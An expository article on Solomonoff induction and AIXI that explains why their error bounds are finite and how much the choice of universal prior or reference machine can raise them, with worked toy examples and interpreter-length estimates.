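# How finite error bounds for universal Bayesian predictors and agents depend on the prior

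## What are Solomonoff induction, AIXI and a universal prior?

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, is a mathematical method for predicting the next item of a sequence when the rule behind the sequence is unknown. It considers every process that a computer program can describe, gives the simpler ones more weight at first, and adjusts the weights as data arrive. AIXI, an agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, uses the same weighted collection of processes to choose actions. No computer can run either of them exactly, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) stresses for AIXI. Theorists use them as ideals to study what learning would look like with unlimited computing power. Both start from a prior, which is the set of weights the learner assigns before seeing any data. A universal prior gives some weight to every computable process.

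### Predicting a sequence

In sequence prediction, a learner reads a stream of zeros and ones and, after each symbol, gives a probability to every symbol that could come next. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that one can restate classification, regression and concept learning as sequence prediction.

A hypothesis here assigns a probability to each possible next symbol, given any history. Rathmanner and Hutter give the examples of a fair coin, where heads has probability 1/2 whatever came before, and a deck of cards in a set order, where the next card in the order has probability 1 and every other card has probability 0. They use "hypothesis", "model" and "environment" interchangeably. The true environment, written μ, is the process that produces the data. The learner does not know which environment is μ, and the theory assumes only that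 μ is on the learner's list of hypotheses.

The learner gives each environment ν on the list a prior weight w_ν, its probability for ν before any data. When a symbol arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each environment by the probability that the symbol had in that environment, and then rescales the weights so that they again add up to one. To predict, the learner averages the predictions of all the environments, using the current weights. This average is the Bayesian mixture, ξ. For a whole string x,

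ξ(x) = Σ_ν w_ν ν(x),

where ν(x) is the probability of x in environment ν.

A list with three entries is enough to show how this works. The entries are "always 1" with prior weight 1/2, a fair coin with weight 1/4, and strict alternation (1, 0, 1, 0 and so on) with weight 1/4. In this example, the true entry is strict alternation.

| Data so far | Weight of "always 1" | Weight of fair coin | Weight of alternation | Probability ξ gives to the symbol that comes next | ξ(data so far) |
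|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.571 | 0.143 | 0.286 | 0.357 | 0.875 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.900 | 0.313 |
| 101 | 0 | 0.111 | 0.889 | 0.944 | 0.281 |
| 1010 | 0 | 0.059 | 0.941 | 0.971 | 0.266 |

The learner's largest loss comes at the second symbol. After a single 1, it still favours "always 1" and gives the coming 0 a probability of only 0.357. The 0 then rules out "always 1", leaving only the coin and alternation. Each further symbol halves the coin's weight relative to alternation's.

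The last column falls, but it never falls below 0.25, which is the prior weight of the true environment. This is no accident of the numbers. The mixture ξ(x) is a sum of terms, none of them negative, and one of the terms is w_μ μ(x). So for every string x

ξ(x) ≥ w_μ μ(x).

However long the data run, the learner's probability for them is never less than w_μ times their true probability.

If only the prior changes, to 0.5 for "always 1", 0.499 for the coin and 0.001 for alternation, the learner still settles on alternation, but it needs nine symbols instead of two before alternation holds more than half the weight. For several steps before that, it predicts the regular sequence almost as if it were a run of coin flips.

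### A list of everything computable

A learner that might face any environment needs more than three hypotheses. Solomonoff's list includes every environment that a program can compute. Writing the list requires a fixed language for the programs, which a universal Turing machine provides. Such a machine can imitate any other Turing machine when given a suitable program. Leon Lang's *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* compares it to a universal programming language such as Python. The universal machine a theorist chooses is called the reference machine.

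The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the string on the reference machine. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) contrasts a string of one million ones, which a few words can describe, with a random string, which has no better description than its bits written out one by one. Similarly, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for an environment μ. The environment may be random, like a fair coin, which has a very short program even though most of the sequences it produces do not have one.

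The standard choice is to make the prior weight w_ν proportional to 2^-K(ν). Each extra bit in the shortest program for ν halves the weight, so an environment that needs 10 bits gets about a thousandth and one that needs 100 bits gets about 10^-30. The programs are written so that no complete program is the beginning of another, which keeps the weights from summing to more than one. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) divides by that sum to make the weights add up to one. Other papers leave the total below one, which changes the weights by no more than a constant factor.

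A second way to construct the prior is to feed the reference machine fair coin flips as its program and take the probability that the output begins with x. A given program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^-ℓ, so shorter programs get more weight without an explicit preference for simplicity. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) credits Wood and colleagues with proving that the two constructions are equivalent, meaning that the probabilities they assign are within a constant factor of each other.

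K is not computable. A search can find shorter and shorter programs for the same data, but no general method can confirm that it has found the shortest. The weights of the ideal predictor are therefore well defined, but no general method can compute them.

With these weights, the inequality above becomes ξ(x) ≥ 2^-K(μ) μ(x), up to a constant factor. This implies Solomonoff's result that the total prediction error is finite and of order K(μ).

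A universal prior is any prior that gives every computable environment a weight above zero. There are many such priors, with a different one for each reference machine. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) also shows that if you shrink all the weights of a universal prior by a common factor and add the freed weight to a single environment, the result is still a universal prior.

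### From predicting to acting

An agent's actions, unlike a predictor's guesses, affect what it sees next, so the definitions need a few more parts. At each time step, the agent takes an action, and the environment responds with an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history is everything that has happened so far. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history.

The agent receives rewards indefinitely, so a policy's score has to discount later ones. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) uses the common geometric discounting, in which the reward k steps ahead has weight (1 − γ)γ^k for a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. These weights sum to 1, so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the score does too. The value V_ν^π of a policy π in an environment ν is the expected score from the current history onwards.

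With γ = 0.99, the next reward carries 1% of the total weight, and the first 69 rewards together carry about half. A policy that earns nothing for 69 steps and full reward from then on therefore has a value of about 0.5 at the start and 1 at step 70.

Value has to include rewards beyond the next one. Hutter gives the example of a series of chess games in which the only reward comes from winning. An agent that considered only its next reward would have no reason to prefer one opening move to another.

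If the agent knew μ, it could find the best policy by calculation alone. It would consider each possible action, each response and its probability, the best action after each response, and so on into the future. Hutter defines AIXI by replacing the unknown μ with the mixture ξ, which now runs over environments that respond to actions. Given the actions, ξ assigns probabilities to observations and rewards. AIXI is the policy with the highest expected value under ξ. The weights in ξ change with experience by the same rule as in the toy example, and at every step AIXI plans with the current weights.

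By construction, no policy does better than AIXI on average over all computable environments, weighted by AIXI's own prior. But an agent acts in only one environment, μ, and a policy with the best average can still do poorly there, particularly if the prior weight w_μ is so small that μ hardly affects the average.

### Finite bounds and limit results

Guarantees for learners come in two kinds, and a good deal hangs on keeping them apart.

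A finite bound limits the total error from the first step onward. In the model case, as Li and Teng state it, the error at each step is the squared difference between the learner's probability for the next symbol and the true one. The expected errors, summed over any number of steps, total at most of order log(1/w_μ), or K(μ) for the standard universal prior. In the toy example, the difference at each step is one minus the probability that ξ gave to the symbol that occurred. The squares of these differences, summed over all steps, come to about 0.44 under the first prior, nearly all of it from the second symbol, and to about 2.3 under the prior that gave alternation a weight of 0.001.

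A limit result describes what happens eventually. Kim and Lee use one called strong asymptotic ε-optimality. At each step, it compares the value of the agent's policy from that step on with the best value available from that step on. It requires that, with probability one, the shortfall eventually settle at ε or less, but it sets no deadline. The comparison also leaves out rewards the agent has already lost, which is why the policy with 69 empty steps had a value of 1 at step 70. An agent can therefore waste its first million steps and still satisfy the definition.

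If the sum of squared errors has a finite bound, the errors must converge to zero, because errors that kept returning above some fixed size would eventually push the sum past the bound. But errors can converge to zero without the sum of their squares being finite. If the squared error at step t is 1/t, for example, the sum passes 14 within a million steps and grows without limit.

AIXI has neither kind of guarantee in general. Hutter concedes, in the same work that sets out AIXI, that no active agent can have bounds like the predictor's. Researchers then conjectured that AIXI would at least converge to optimal behaviour in every computable environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports that this is false in general, because AIXI never does so under some universal priors. Kim and Lee cite a broader negative result by Lattimore and Hutter that no deterministic policy,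 including AIXI, is strongly asymptotically ε-optimal for any ε below 1/4.

The predictor's finite error bound includes a number that depends on the prior. This number is finite for every computable μ, but Young (2026) notes in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that a sufficiently poor choice of reference machine makes it arbitrarily large. Rathmanner and Hutter observe that the effect of initial beliefs fades over a long enough period, but they add that in practice these beliefs matter and one should choose them sensibly. Lang guesses that when the history is short, the priors evolution has given people may serve them better than Solomonoff's.

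An early deployer, someone who relies on the system from its first steps, has only that short history, and the learner can still make more of the errors that the bound allows. If the bound contains a constant that depends on the prior, what can an early deployer count on?

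## How many errors does Solomonoff induction make, and why is the total finite?

The size of the total depends on what counts as an error. If the source μ is deterministic, the learner makes at most about K(μ) wrong guesses, however long the data run. If μ is random, even a predictor that uses μ itself may keep guessing wrong forever, but the total squared difference between the learner's probabilities and the true ones stays finite. Both results follow from the inequality ξ(x) ≥ w_μ μ(x).

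### One wrong guess costs one bit

Suppose μ produces one particular sequence with certainty, as in the toy example of strict alternation. At each step, the learner guesses the symbol that ξ makes most probable. If the guess is wrong, the symbol that did occur had a probability of at most 1/2, because the guessed symbol had at least as much. The probability that ξ assigns to the whole string is the product of the probabilities it assigned to each symbol that occurred, given the symbols before it. Each wrong guess therefore at least halves the product, and a right guess cannot raise it.

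The product starts at 1 and never falls below w_μ, since μ(x) = 1 for the true string. After k wrong guesses it is at most 2^-k, so

k ≤ log₂(1/w_μ),

which is K(μ) when the prior weight is 2^-K(μ). Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, gives this argument as an elementary alternative to his general bounds. An environment whose shortest program has 1,000 bits (125 bytes) can cause at most 1,000 wrong guesses in an endless sequence.

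The weights also show why the total is finite. The current weight of the true environment is w_μ μ(x)/ξ(x), so each wrong guess at least doubles it, and no weight can exceed 1. In the toy example, the wrong guess at the second symbol raised the weight of alternation from 0.286 to 0.8.

With the first prior of that example, alternation has weight 1/4, so the bound is two wrong guesses, and the learner makes one. With the second prior, alternation has weight only 0.001, so the bound is nine, but the learner again makes one. The error count misses most of the harm from the second prior because the next predictions are correct but close to coin flips, with probability 0.504 on the correct third symbol and 0.508 on the fourth. The squared gaps do include the uncertainty in these predictions.

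For deterministic sources, the gaps have a finite sum even without squaring. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, shows that the shortfalls 1 − p, where p is the learner's probability for the symbol that comes next, sum to at most ln(1/w_μ). This follows because 1 − p is never more than −ln p, and the sum of −ln p over all steps is −ln ξ(x), which is at most ln(1/w_μ). Under the first toy prior, the shortfalls sum to about 0.98, and the bound is ln 4, or about 1.39.

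### The proof for random sources

When μ is a fair coin, every predictor guesses wrong half the time on average. A useful error bound therefore has to compare the learner with an informed predictor, which knows μ and uses its probabilities.

The comparison starts with log loss. If a predictor gave probability p to the symbol that occurred, its log loss at that step is −ln p. A probability of 1 costs nothing, 1/2 costs 0.69 and 1/1000 costs 6.9. Probabilities multiply along a string and logarithms turn products into sums, so the total log loss on a string x is −ln ξ(x) for the learner and −ln μ(x) for the informed predictor. The learner's excess is the difference:

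ln(μ(x)/ξ(x)) ≤ ln(1/w_μ).

Taking logarithms of the inequality ξ(x) ≥ w_μ μ(x) shows that the log loss of ξ exceeds that of μ by at most log₂(1/w_μ) bits on every string x. The same bound therefore holds for D, the average excess over strings drawn from μ. Under the standard prior, w_μ = 2^(−K(μ)), so D is at most K(μ) bits, the length of the shortest program that fully describes μ.

The next step divides D among the individual predictions. Let h stand for the history before step t. By the chain rule of probability, μ(x) is the product of the factors μ(x_t | h), one for each step, and ξ(x) is the product of the factors ξ(x_t | h). So the logarithm of μ(x)/ξ(x) is a sum with one term per step. Averaging the term for step t over the next symbol gives

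d_t = Σ_a μ(a | h) ln( μ(a | h) / ξ(a | h) ),

where a runs over the possible symbols. This is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, between the true probabilities and the learner's. D is the sum of the expected values of d_t over all steps. On a single symbol the learner may by luck have less log loss than the informed predictor, but d_t averages over the symbols and is never negative. That matters, because it means that no gain at one step can pay for a loss at another, and a ceiling on the sum really does limit each part of it.

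It remains to get from relative entropy to squared error. For binary data, let y be the true probability that the next symbol is 1 and z the learner's. Then

2(y − z)² ≤ y ln(y/z) + (1 − y) ln((1 − y)/(1 − z)).

The right-hand side is d_t. For example, if the coin is fair and the learner gives probability 0.9 to a 1, the left side is 0.32 and the right side is 0.51. For any fixed y, the right side minus the left side is zero at z = y, and its slope in z is (z − y)(1/(z(1 − z)) − 4). The second factor is never negative, because z(1 − z) is at most 1/4, so the difference falls until z reaches y and rises afterwards. Its lowest value is therefore zero, so the inequality always holds.

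Adding up over all steps and taking expected values gives the theorem that Solomonoff published in 1978, in *Complexity-Based Induction Systems*:

Σ_t E[(y_t − z_t)²] ≤ ½ D ≤ ½ ln 2 · K(μ).

Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* states the bound in this form, with the factor ½. For K(μ) = 1,000, the sum is at most about 347. In the toy example, where the bound is ½ ln(1/w_μ), the sum is 0.44 against a bound of 0.69 for the first prior, and 2.3 against a bound of 3.45 for the second.

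Other papers write the bound as ln 2 · K(μ), without the factor ½, because they add the squared gaps for both symbols. The gap for 0 is as large as the gap for 1, so the sum doubles. The doubled form is the one that extends to larger alphabets, as Hutter shows in *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences*. He puts the symbols to which the learner gives too little probability in one group and the rest in another, then treats each group as one symbol. Merging symbols in this way cannot increase the relative entropy. Within a group all the gaps have the same sign, so their squares add up to no more than the square of the group's total gap. Applying the two-symbol inequality to the groups therefore proves the bound for the full alphabet. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) extends the result to countably infinite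 alphabets, with a different measure of the gap.

| Quantity, added up over all steps | Ceiling | Ceiling for K(μ) = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong guesses, deterministic source | K(μ) | 1,000 |
| Expected excess log loss (natural logarithm) | ln 2 · K(μ) | 693 |
| Expected squared gap, one of two symbols | ½ ln 2 · K(μ) | 347 |
| Expected squared gaps, all symbols | ln 2 · K(μ) | 693 |

Strictly, K(μ) stands for K(μ) plus a constant throughout, and the constant does not depend on the data.

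A bound on the sum also limits how often the learner can make large errors. If the expected squared gaps add up to at most c, the expected number of steps with a gap above ε is at most c/ε², though the bound doesn't determine when those steps occur. For binary data and K(μ) = 1,000, the learner's probability can be off by more than 0.1 at no more than about 34,700 steps on average, and by more than 0.01 at no more than about 3.5 million.

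These are averages over the data that μ might produce. A single run could be worse, but it is unlikely to be much worse. Hutter reports a bound for the squared Hellinger distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities. The chance that its total over a run exceeds ln(1/w_μ) by more than c is at most e^(−c/2). In the example with K(μ) = 1,000, ln(1/w_μ) is about 693, so the chance of a total above 703 is less than 1%.

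### From probabilities to decisions

People who use a predictor usually care about the consequences of its errors. Solomonoff's theorem does not settle how bad these are, even when they are measured simply by the number of wrong guesses. Hutter points out that the theorem alone allows the learner to make infinitely many wrong guesses on average when the informed predictor makes only finitely many. Suppose the informed predictor's chance of a wrong guess at step n shrinks like 1/n², and the learner's like 1/n. The informed predictor's chances add up to a finite number and the learner's do not, but the squared differences still have a finite sum, as the theorem requires. Ruling this case out takes a separate argument.

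Hutter's general setting has a loss between 0 and 1 at each step, which depends on the action taken and the symbol that follows. His example is a choice between an umbrella and sunglasses:

| | Sunny | Rainy |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Sunglasses | 0 | 1 |

If the probability of rain is p, the expected loss is 0.1 + 0.2p with the umbrella and p with the sunglasses, so the umbrella is better when p is above 1/8. A learner that puts the chance of rain at 40% when it is 80% incurs no extra loss, because it would take the umbrella at either probability. It incurs extra loss only when 1/8 lies between its probability and the true one.

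Let L be the total expected loss of the informed predictor over some stretch of time. Hutter gives the following bound for a learner that always takes the action with the lowest expected loss under ξ:

extra loss ≤ 2 ln 2 · K(μ) + 2√(L · ln 2 · K(μ)).

If K(μ) = 1,000 and L = 10,000, then ln 2 · K(μ) is about 693. The first term of the bound is about 1,386 and the second is about 5,266, so the learner loses at most about 6,650 more than the informed predictor. A slightly tighter bound, D + √(4LD + D²), lowers this to about 6,000.

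| Informed predictor's loss L | Most extra loss for K(μ) = 1,000 | Extra loss as a share of L |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,386 | – |
| 10,000 | 6,652 | 67% |
| 1,000,000 | 54,042 | 5.4% |
| 100,000,000 | 527,940 | 0.5% |

So if the informed predictor's total loss L is finite, the learner's is finite too. If L grows without limit, as it does for someone betting on coin flips, the bound on the learner's extra loss does too, but much more slowly than L, and the average extra loss per step goes to zero. For example, if the informed predictor loses 0.1 per step, L reaches 10,000 after 100,000 steps, and the bound allows the learner an average extra loss of 0.067 per step. After ten million steps, it allows 0.005.

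The square root comes from the squared gaps, as the case of plain wrong guesses shows. Suppose that at some step the informed predictor guesses symbol a and the learner guesses b. Let x be the true probability of a minus that of b, which is also the learner's extra chance of being wrong. The learner gave b at least as much probability as a, so its gaps on the two symbols add up to at least x, and their squares add up to at least x²/2. For example, if the true probabilities are 0.7 for a and 0.3 for b, then x is 0.4 and the learner must be off by at least 0.2 on each. A small extra chance of error therefore requires only a much smaller squared gap.

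Now add up over time. Let S be the total expected squared gap, Q the expected number of steps at which the two guesses differ, N the informed predictor's expected number of wrong guesses and r the learner's extra ones. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns the relation between x and the squared gap into r ≤ √(2QS). Whenever the guesses differ, at least one of them is wrong, so Q is at most N + (N + r). Putting this in and solving for r gives

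r ≤ S + √(4NS + S²) ≤ 2S + 2√(NS),

and S is at most ln 2 · K(μ). For arbitrary losses the formula has the same shape, with D in place of S. The replacement is necessary, because Hutter constructs a two-symbol example in which the version with S fails.

How soon such a bound guarantees an expected profit depends on how noisy the source is. Hutter's example is a betting game with two dice, one with four black and two white faces and the other with two black and four white. The dealer chooses the die for each round by a fixed rule, such as whether the corresponding digit of π is a 7. A bet costs $3 and pays back $5 if the colour is right. Someone who knows the rule wins two rounds in three and makes 33 cents a round on average. Hutter calculates that a learner who uses ξ and bets on the more probable colour will be ahead, in expectation, after at most about 330 · ln 2 · K(μ) rounds. This is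 about 4,600 rounds if the game takes 20 bits to describe and 229,000 if it takes 1,000. Before then, the bound does not rule out an expected loss. Hutter attributes the large factor to the noise, which makes the average profit per round small compared with the amounts bet and paid out.

A player in this game also needs a sensible rule for using the probabilities. One who knows the true probabilities but picks colours at random in proportion to them is, on average, wrong in 4/9 of the rounds and loses 22 cents a round.

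### Could the bounds be smaller?

In general, the error bounds cannot be improved, or not by much. An example for deterministic sources is the list of all 2^n binary strings of length n, with equal prior weights. For any predictor that makes definite guesses, the list contains a string that differs from the predictor's guess at every step, so the predictor makes n errors on that string. This equals the upper bound from the one-bit argument, log₂(2^n) = n.

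Hutter builds a similar example for random sources. At each of n steps, one symbol has probability ½(1 + ε) and the other ½(1 − ε), and the list contains one environment for every possible sequence of favoured symbols. Under equal prior weights, ξ always gives each symbol probability 1/2, because the bias at one step carries no information about the bias at the next. Suppose the learner breaks these ties by guessing 0, and the true environment always favours 1. With n = 100 and ε = 0.2, the informed predictor makes N = 40 errors on average and the learner makes 60. The squared gaps sum to S = 2, so the bound on extra errors, S + √(4NS + S²), is 2 + √324 = 20, which is exactly the number the learner makes.

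This worst case assumes a predictor that ignores the history. For predictors that adapt, Hutter averages over all the environments on the list. Any predictor is wrong half the time on average, so in at least one environment it makes at least half of the extra errors in the bound. When he wrote the paper in 2003, Hutter did not know whether the remaining factor of two could be removed.

Hutter constructed the lists and weights in both examples to prove that the theorems can't be improved without assuming more about the source or the loss. The examples don't show that a typical source comes near the bound. With more assumptions, the square root can disappear. If the learner may report any number between 0 and 1 and is scored by squared error or log loss, its total extra loss is at most ln(1/w_μ), however much the informed predictor loses. The square root also disappears for plain guesses on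 binary data if the true probabilities always differ from 1/2 by more than ε. The learner's guess can then differ from the informed one only when its probability is off by more than ε, so the extra wrong guesses total at most ln(1/w_μ)/ε².

In the dice game the distance is 1/6, so with K(μ) = 1,000 the number of extra wrong bets never exceeds about 25,000. The square-root bound allows about 97,500 after ten million rounds, and it keeps growing. In the early rounds, though, the square-root bound is lower.

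### What the proof takes for granted

The proof does not assume that symbols are independent, and the source may change its behaviour over time in any way that a program can describe. However, the proof does need three things.

The first assumption is that μ is on the list, which for Solomonoff's list means that μ is computable. Hutter considers this a weak assumption, on the grounds that all valid physical theories are computable to arbitrary precision. He also shows that if μ is missing but the list contains a substitute whose total relative entropy from μ, over all time, is at most c, then D is at most ln(1/w) + c, where w is the substitute's prior weight. This does not give a finite bound when the substitute is off by the same amount at every step, because c then grows with the length of the data.

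In a common statistical problem, a coin's bias can be any real number between 0 and 1, and most real numbers are not computable. If the learner spreads its prior smoothly over all possible biases, no single bias has positive weight, so the proof, which needs a positive w_μ, does not apply. Hutter gives a bound for such families that grows with n, the number of symbols so far. For d unknown parameters it contains the term (d/2) ln(n/2π), which is about 6 for one coin and a million flips. The total is then infinite in principle but grows very slowly.

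The second requirement is that the learner predicts with the exact mixture. The argument above needs the term w_μ μ(x) in ξ(x), so if a learner drops or underestimates this term, the constant in its bound changes or no such constant exists. Some programs print part of a sequence and then stop, so the raw probabilities of the next symbol add up to less than one. Hutter rescales them at every step. This changes the mixture, but it can only raise the probability of a string, so the inequality still holds.

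Finally, the predictions must not influence the data, because the proof compares the learner and the informed predictor on the same strings, averaging over those that μ produces. Weather forecasting meets this condition, since taking an umbrella has no appreciable effect on the weather. But a large investor's purchases move the share price, so after buying, the investor never sees the prices that would have followed a sale and cannot learn from them.

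## How much can a different universal prior worsen the prediction bound?

Changing the reference machine raises the bound on wrong guesses by at most c, the compiler constant, which depends on the two machines but not on the environment. This constant is finite for any two machines the theory admits, but it can be arbitrarily large.

### One interpreter serves every environment

Suppose a theorist who has measured complexity on machine U switches to machine V. Since V is universal, it can run an interpreter, which is a program that reads any program written for U and does what U would have done with it. Let c be the length of this interpreter in bits. The interpreter followed by U's shortest program for μ is a program for μ on V, so

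K_V(μ) ≤ K_U(μ) + c.

This is the invariance theorem, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin each arrived at independently between 1964 and 1966, according to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008). The same interpreter works for every μ, so c is the same for all environments. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of Lisp and Python, whose complexity measures differ by at most a fixed constant for all strings.

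The bound increases by a larger factor for simpler sources. With c = 200, the upper bound on wrong guesses for a deterministic source of 1,000 bits rises from 1,000 to 1,200. For a source of 20 bits, it rises from 20 to 220, which is eleven times as high.

The theorem requires V to run U's programs with only a fixed number of extra bits, and not every universal machine can. The lecture notes describe one that reads its input in unary, where a number q is written as q ones. It can run any program, but a 20-bit program may take about a million symbols to write, and no constant bounds the extra length for all programs. The theory therefore allows only reference machines for which a fixed c exists.

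The coin-flip construction of the prior gives a slightly stronger result. If V receives random bits as its program, they begin with the interpreter with probability 2^-c, and from then on V behaves like U with random bits. So for every string x

ξ_V(x) ≥ 2^-c ξ_U(x).

The learner's log loss on V therefore exceeds its log loss on U by at most c bits on every string, even one that no computable process produced. For wrong guesses, this kind of guarantee applies only to the upper bound. When the probabilities are close to even, changing them slightly can reverse many guesses, so the number of errors may rise by more than c while staying within the new bound.

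### Changing the weights directly

One can also change the prior without mentioning machines, by the reweighting that Leike and Hutter showed to preserve universality. If the old mixture keeps a fraction δ of the weight, every environment has at least δ times its old weight, so

log₂(1/w′_μ) ≤ log₂(1/w_μ) + log₂(1/δ),

where w′_μ is the new weight. Keeping half the old mixture costs at most one bit, keeping a thousandth costs about 10, and keeping 10^-30 costs about 100. An interpreter of c bits corresponds to δ = 2^-c.

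The two priors in the toy example differ in this way. The second gives 0.4% of its weight to the first, and 49.8% each to "always 1" and the fair coin. log₂(1/0.004) is about 8, which accounts for the rise in the bound for alternation from two wrong guesses to nine.

A change of prior can also lower the bound, but Hutter shows that a computable prior can bring it below K(μ) by at most about the length of the shortest program for that prior. To lower the bound by 500 bits for one complicated source, a designer has to put about 500 bits of information into the prior.

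### Why c has no ceiling

The fraction δ can be any positive rational number, so log₂(1/δ) can be arbitrarily large. The choice of machine is just as free. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes a hypothetical universal machine built to print strings of zeros less often than any other strings of the same length, which makes a string of zeros the most complex string of its length on that machine. Conversely, *LT^2C^2* (2013) notes that for any given sequence, there is a machine on which that sequence has minimal complexity.

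The easiest way to make c large is to pad the programs, so that V runs a program of U only if m zeros precede it and prints nothing otherwise. The shortest program for each sequence is then m bits longer. Leike and Hutter remark that if the shortest program for a deterministic sequence is longer than m bits, there is no guarantee of fewer than m errors. With m = 1,000, even an endless row of ones has a bound above 1,000, and a learner could guess wrong at each of the first 1,000 steps without violating it.

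But on this machine the learner makes exactly the same predictions as on U, because padding multiplies every prior weight by the same factor, 2^-m, and rescaling cancels it. Only the bound is worse, so a large K(μ) is not by itself evidence that a learner will do badly.

### A machine that wastes the first m steps

Leike and Hutter use a machine that scrambles the agent's actions to construct a prior under which AIXI rates all actions equally good. The version for prediction below adapts their construction to scramble the output instead, and does not appear in their paper.

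Let V split its program into the first m bits, s, and the rest, p. V runs U on p and xors the first m bits of the output with s, flipping each bit where s has a 1. It leaves all later bits unchanged. For example, if U prints 1111… and s is 010, V prints 1011…. When s is all zeros, V does exactly what U does, so V is universal and c is at most m.

Now feed V with coin flips. Each bit of s is 1 with probability 1/2, and flipping a bit with probability 1/2 makes it equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever it was before. For a string x of length t, with t at most m, this gives

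ξ_V(x) = 2^-t Σ_y ξ_U(y),

where y runs over all strings of length t. The right-hand side does not depend on x. So the learner gives 0 and 1 equal probability at each of the first m steps, whatever the sequence.

Nor do these steps teach the learner anything about what comes later. If z is a continuation after step m, then

ξ_V(xz) = 2^-m Σ_y ξ_U(yz),

where y now runs over all strings of length m. Again x has dropped out. A thousand ones in a row and a thousand random bits leave the learner with the same predictions for step 1,001, namely those of a learner on U that never saw the first thousand symbols.

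On a deterministic source, the learner incurs m bits of log loss over the first m steps, and the squared gaps add up to m/4. The number of wrong guesses depends on how the learner breaks ties. If it guesses 0 whenever the odds are even and the sequence begins with m ones, it is wrong at all m steps. If it breaks ties at random, it is wrong at about half of them.

A bad prior can also make the learner almost certain of a single false prediction. Rathmanner and Hutter observe that for any short sequence x and any finite continuation y, one can choose a machine that predicts y after x. Giving all but a fraction δ of the prior weight to an environment that prints x and then y has the same effect. If the true sequence differs from y at the first symbol after x, the learner will have given that symbol a probability of about δ or less, and the bad environment then drops out of the mixture. With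 δ = 2^-1000, this change adds 1,000 bits to the bound. The xor machine with m = 1,000 adds the same amount, but by leaving the learner undecided on 1,000 predictions.

### How long are real interpreters?

The xor machine is a contrived example. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* reports that in 1965 Kolmogorov expected complexities on "reasonable" machines to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. Programmers have since written interpreters short enough to test this expectation.

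Some of the shortest interpreters are written in binary lambda calculus, a language whose programs consist only of functions applied to other functions. *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic* (Tromp, 2006) gives a 124-bit interpreter for combinatory logic, which builds everything from two fixed functions. Tromp's universal machine for the lambda calculus itself takes 236 bits. The IOCCC, a contest for deliberately obscure C programs, lists a 232-bit version, and the same machine takes 650 bytes, or 5,200 bits, in C.

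For comparison, Tromp cites a 1,269-bit interpreter for Brainfuck, a language with eight instructions, written in Brainfuck itself, and a universal Turing machine by Roger Penrose that takes 5,495 bits. *LambdaLisp* is a Lisp interpreter written as a single lambda calculus term that fills 42 pages. At a conservative estimate of 1,000 bits per page, it takes 42,000 bits. Much of that implements conveniences such as object-oriented programming, which a bare interpreter could leave out.

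The table compares these lengths with three lifetimes. For a deterministic source, each entry is the most that c extra bits could add to the bound on wrong guesses, as a share of the steps in that lifetime.

| Interpreter | Length in bits | 100 steps | 10,000 steps | 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combinatory logic, in binary lambda calculus | 124 | all | 1.2% | 0.001% |
| Binary lambda calculus, in itself | 232 | all | 2.3% | 0.002% |
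| Brainfuck, in itself | 1,269 | all | 13% | 0.01% |
| Binary lambda calculus, in C | 5,200 | all | 52% | 0.05% |
| Penrose's universal Turing machine | 5,495 | all | 55% | 0.05% |
| LambdaLisp, at 1,000 bits a page | 42,000 | all | all | 0.4% |

These figures are only a rough guide to c. A published interpreter gives an upper limit, because someone may find a shorter one. The length of an interpreter written in the language it interprets indicates how many bits it takes to specify a small universal machine, but it isn't strictly a compiler constant, since a machine can run its own programs without an interpreter. Kolmogorov's guess seems right for the most compact languages, but too low by a factor of ten or more for the C language.

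### Long runs and short runs

None of these constants matters much over ten million steps. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* concludes more generally that the constant may be large but is irrelevant for long enough strings. Leike and Hutter likewise hold that compression and prediction work for any choice of machine.

At 100 steps, even the shortest interpreter in the table is longer than the run, and the bound on wrong guesses no longer rules anything out. *LT^2C^2*, which deals with short sequences, treats this as a fundamental problem. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) notes that the choice of machine matters less as strings get longer, but that c can be arbitrarily large and have a very large effect on short ones. The invariance theorem does not show how long a string must be before the choice matters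 little, because, as *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy and Local Estimations* (2016) points out, it contains no information about the speed of convergence.

These results are compatible because they fix different things first. For any fixed machine, c becomes an arbitrarily small share of the steps as the run gets longer, but for any fixed run length T, the xor machine with m = T keeps the learner at even odds until the end. Someone who relies on the predictor has a particular machine and a particular run, so the useful comparison is whether c or T is larger.

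For decisions about random sources, the effect of c grows with the informed predictor's loss L, because the bound on extra loss contains the square root of L · K(μ). With K(μ) = 1,000 and L = 10,000, another 232 bits raise the bound from about 6,650 to 7,550. When L is a million, the same 232 bits add about 6,100, though the increase falls from 9% of L to 0.6%. In the dice game, where the guaranteed break-even point was about 330 · ln 2 · K(μ) rounds, each extra bit delays it by about 229 rounds, so 232 bits delay it by about 53,000.

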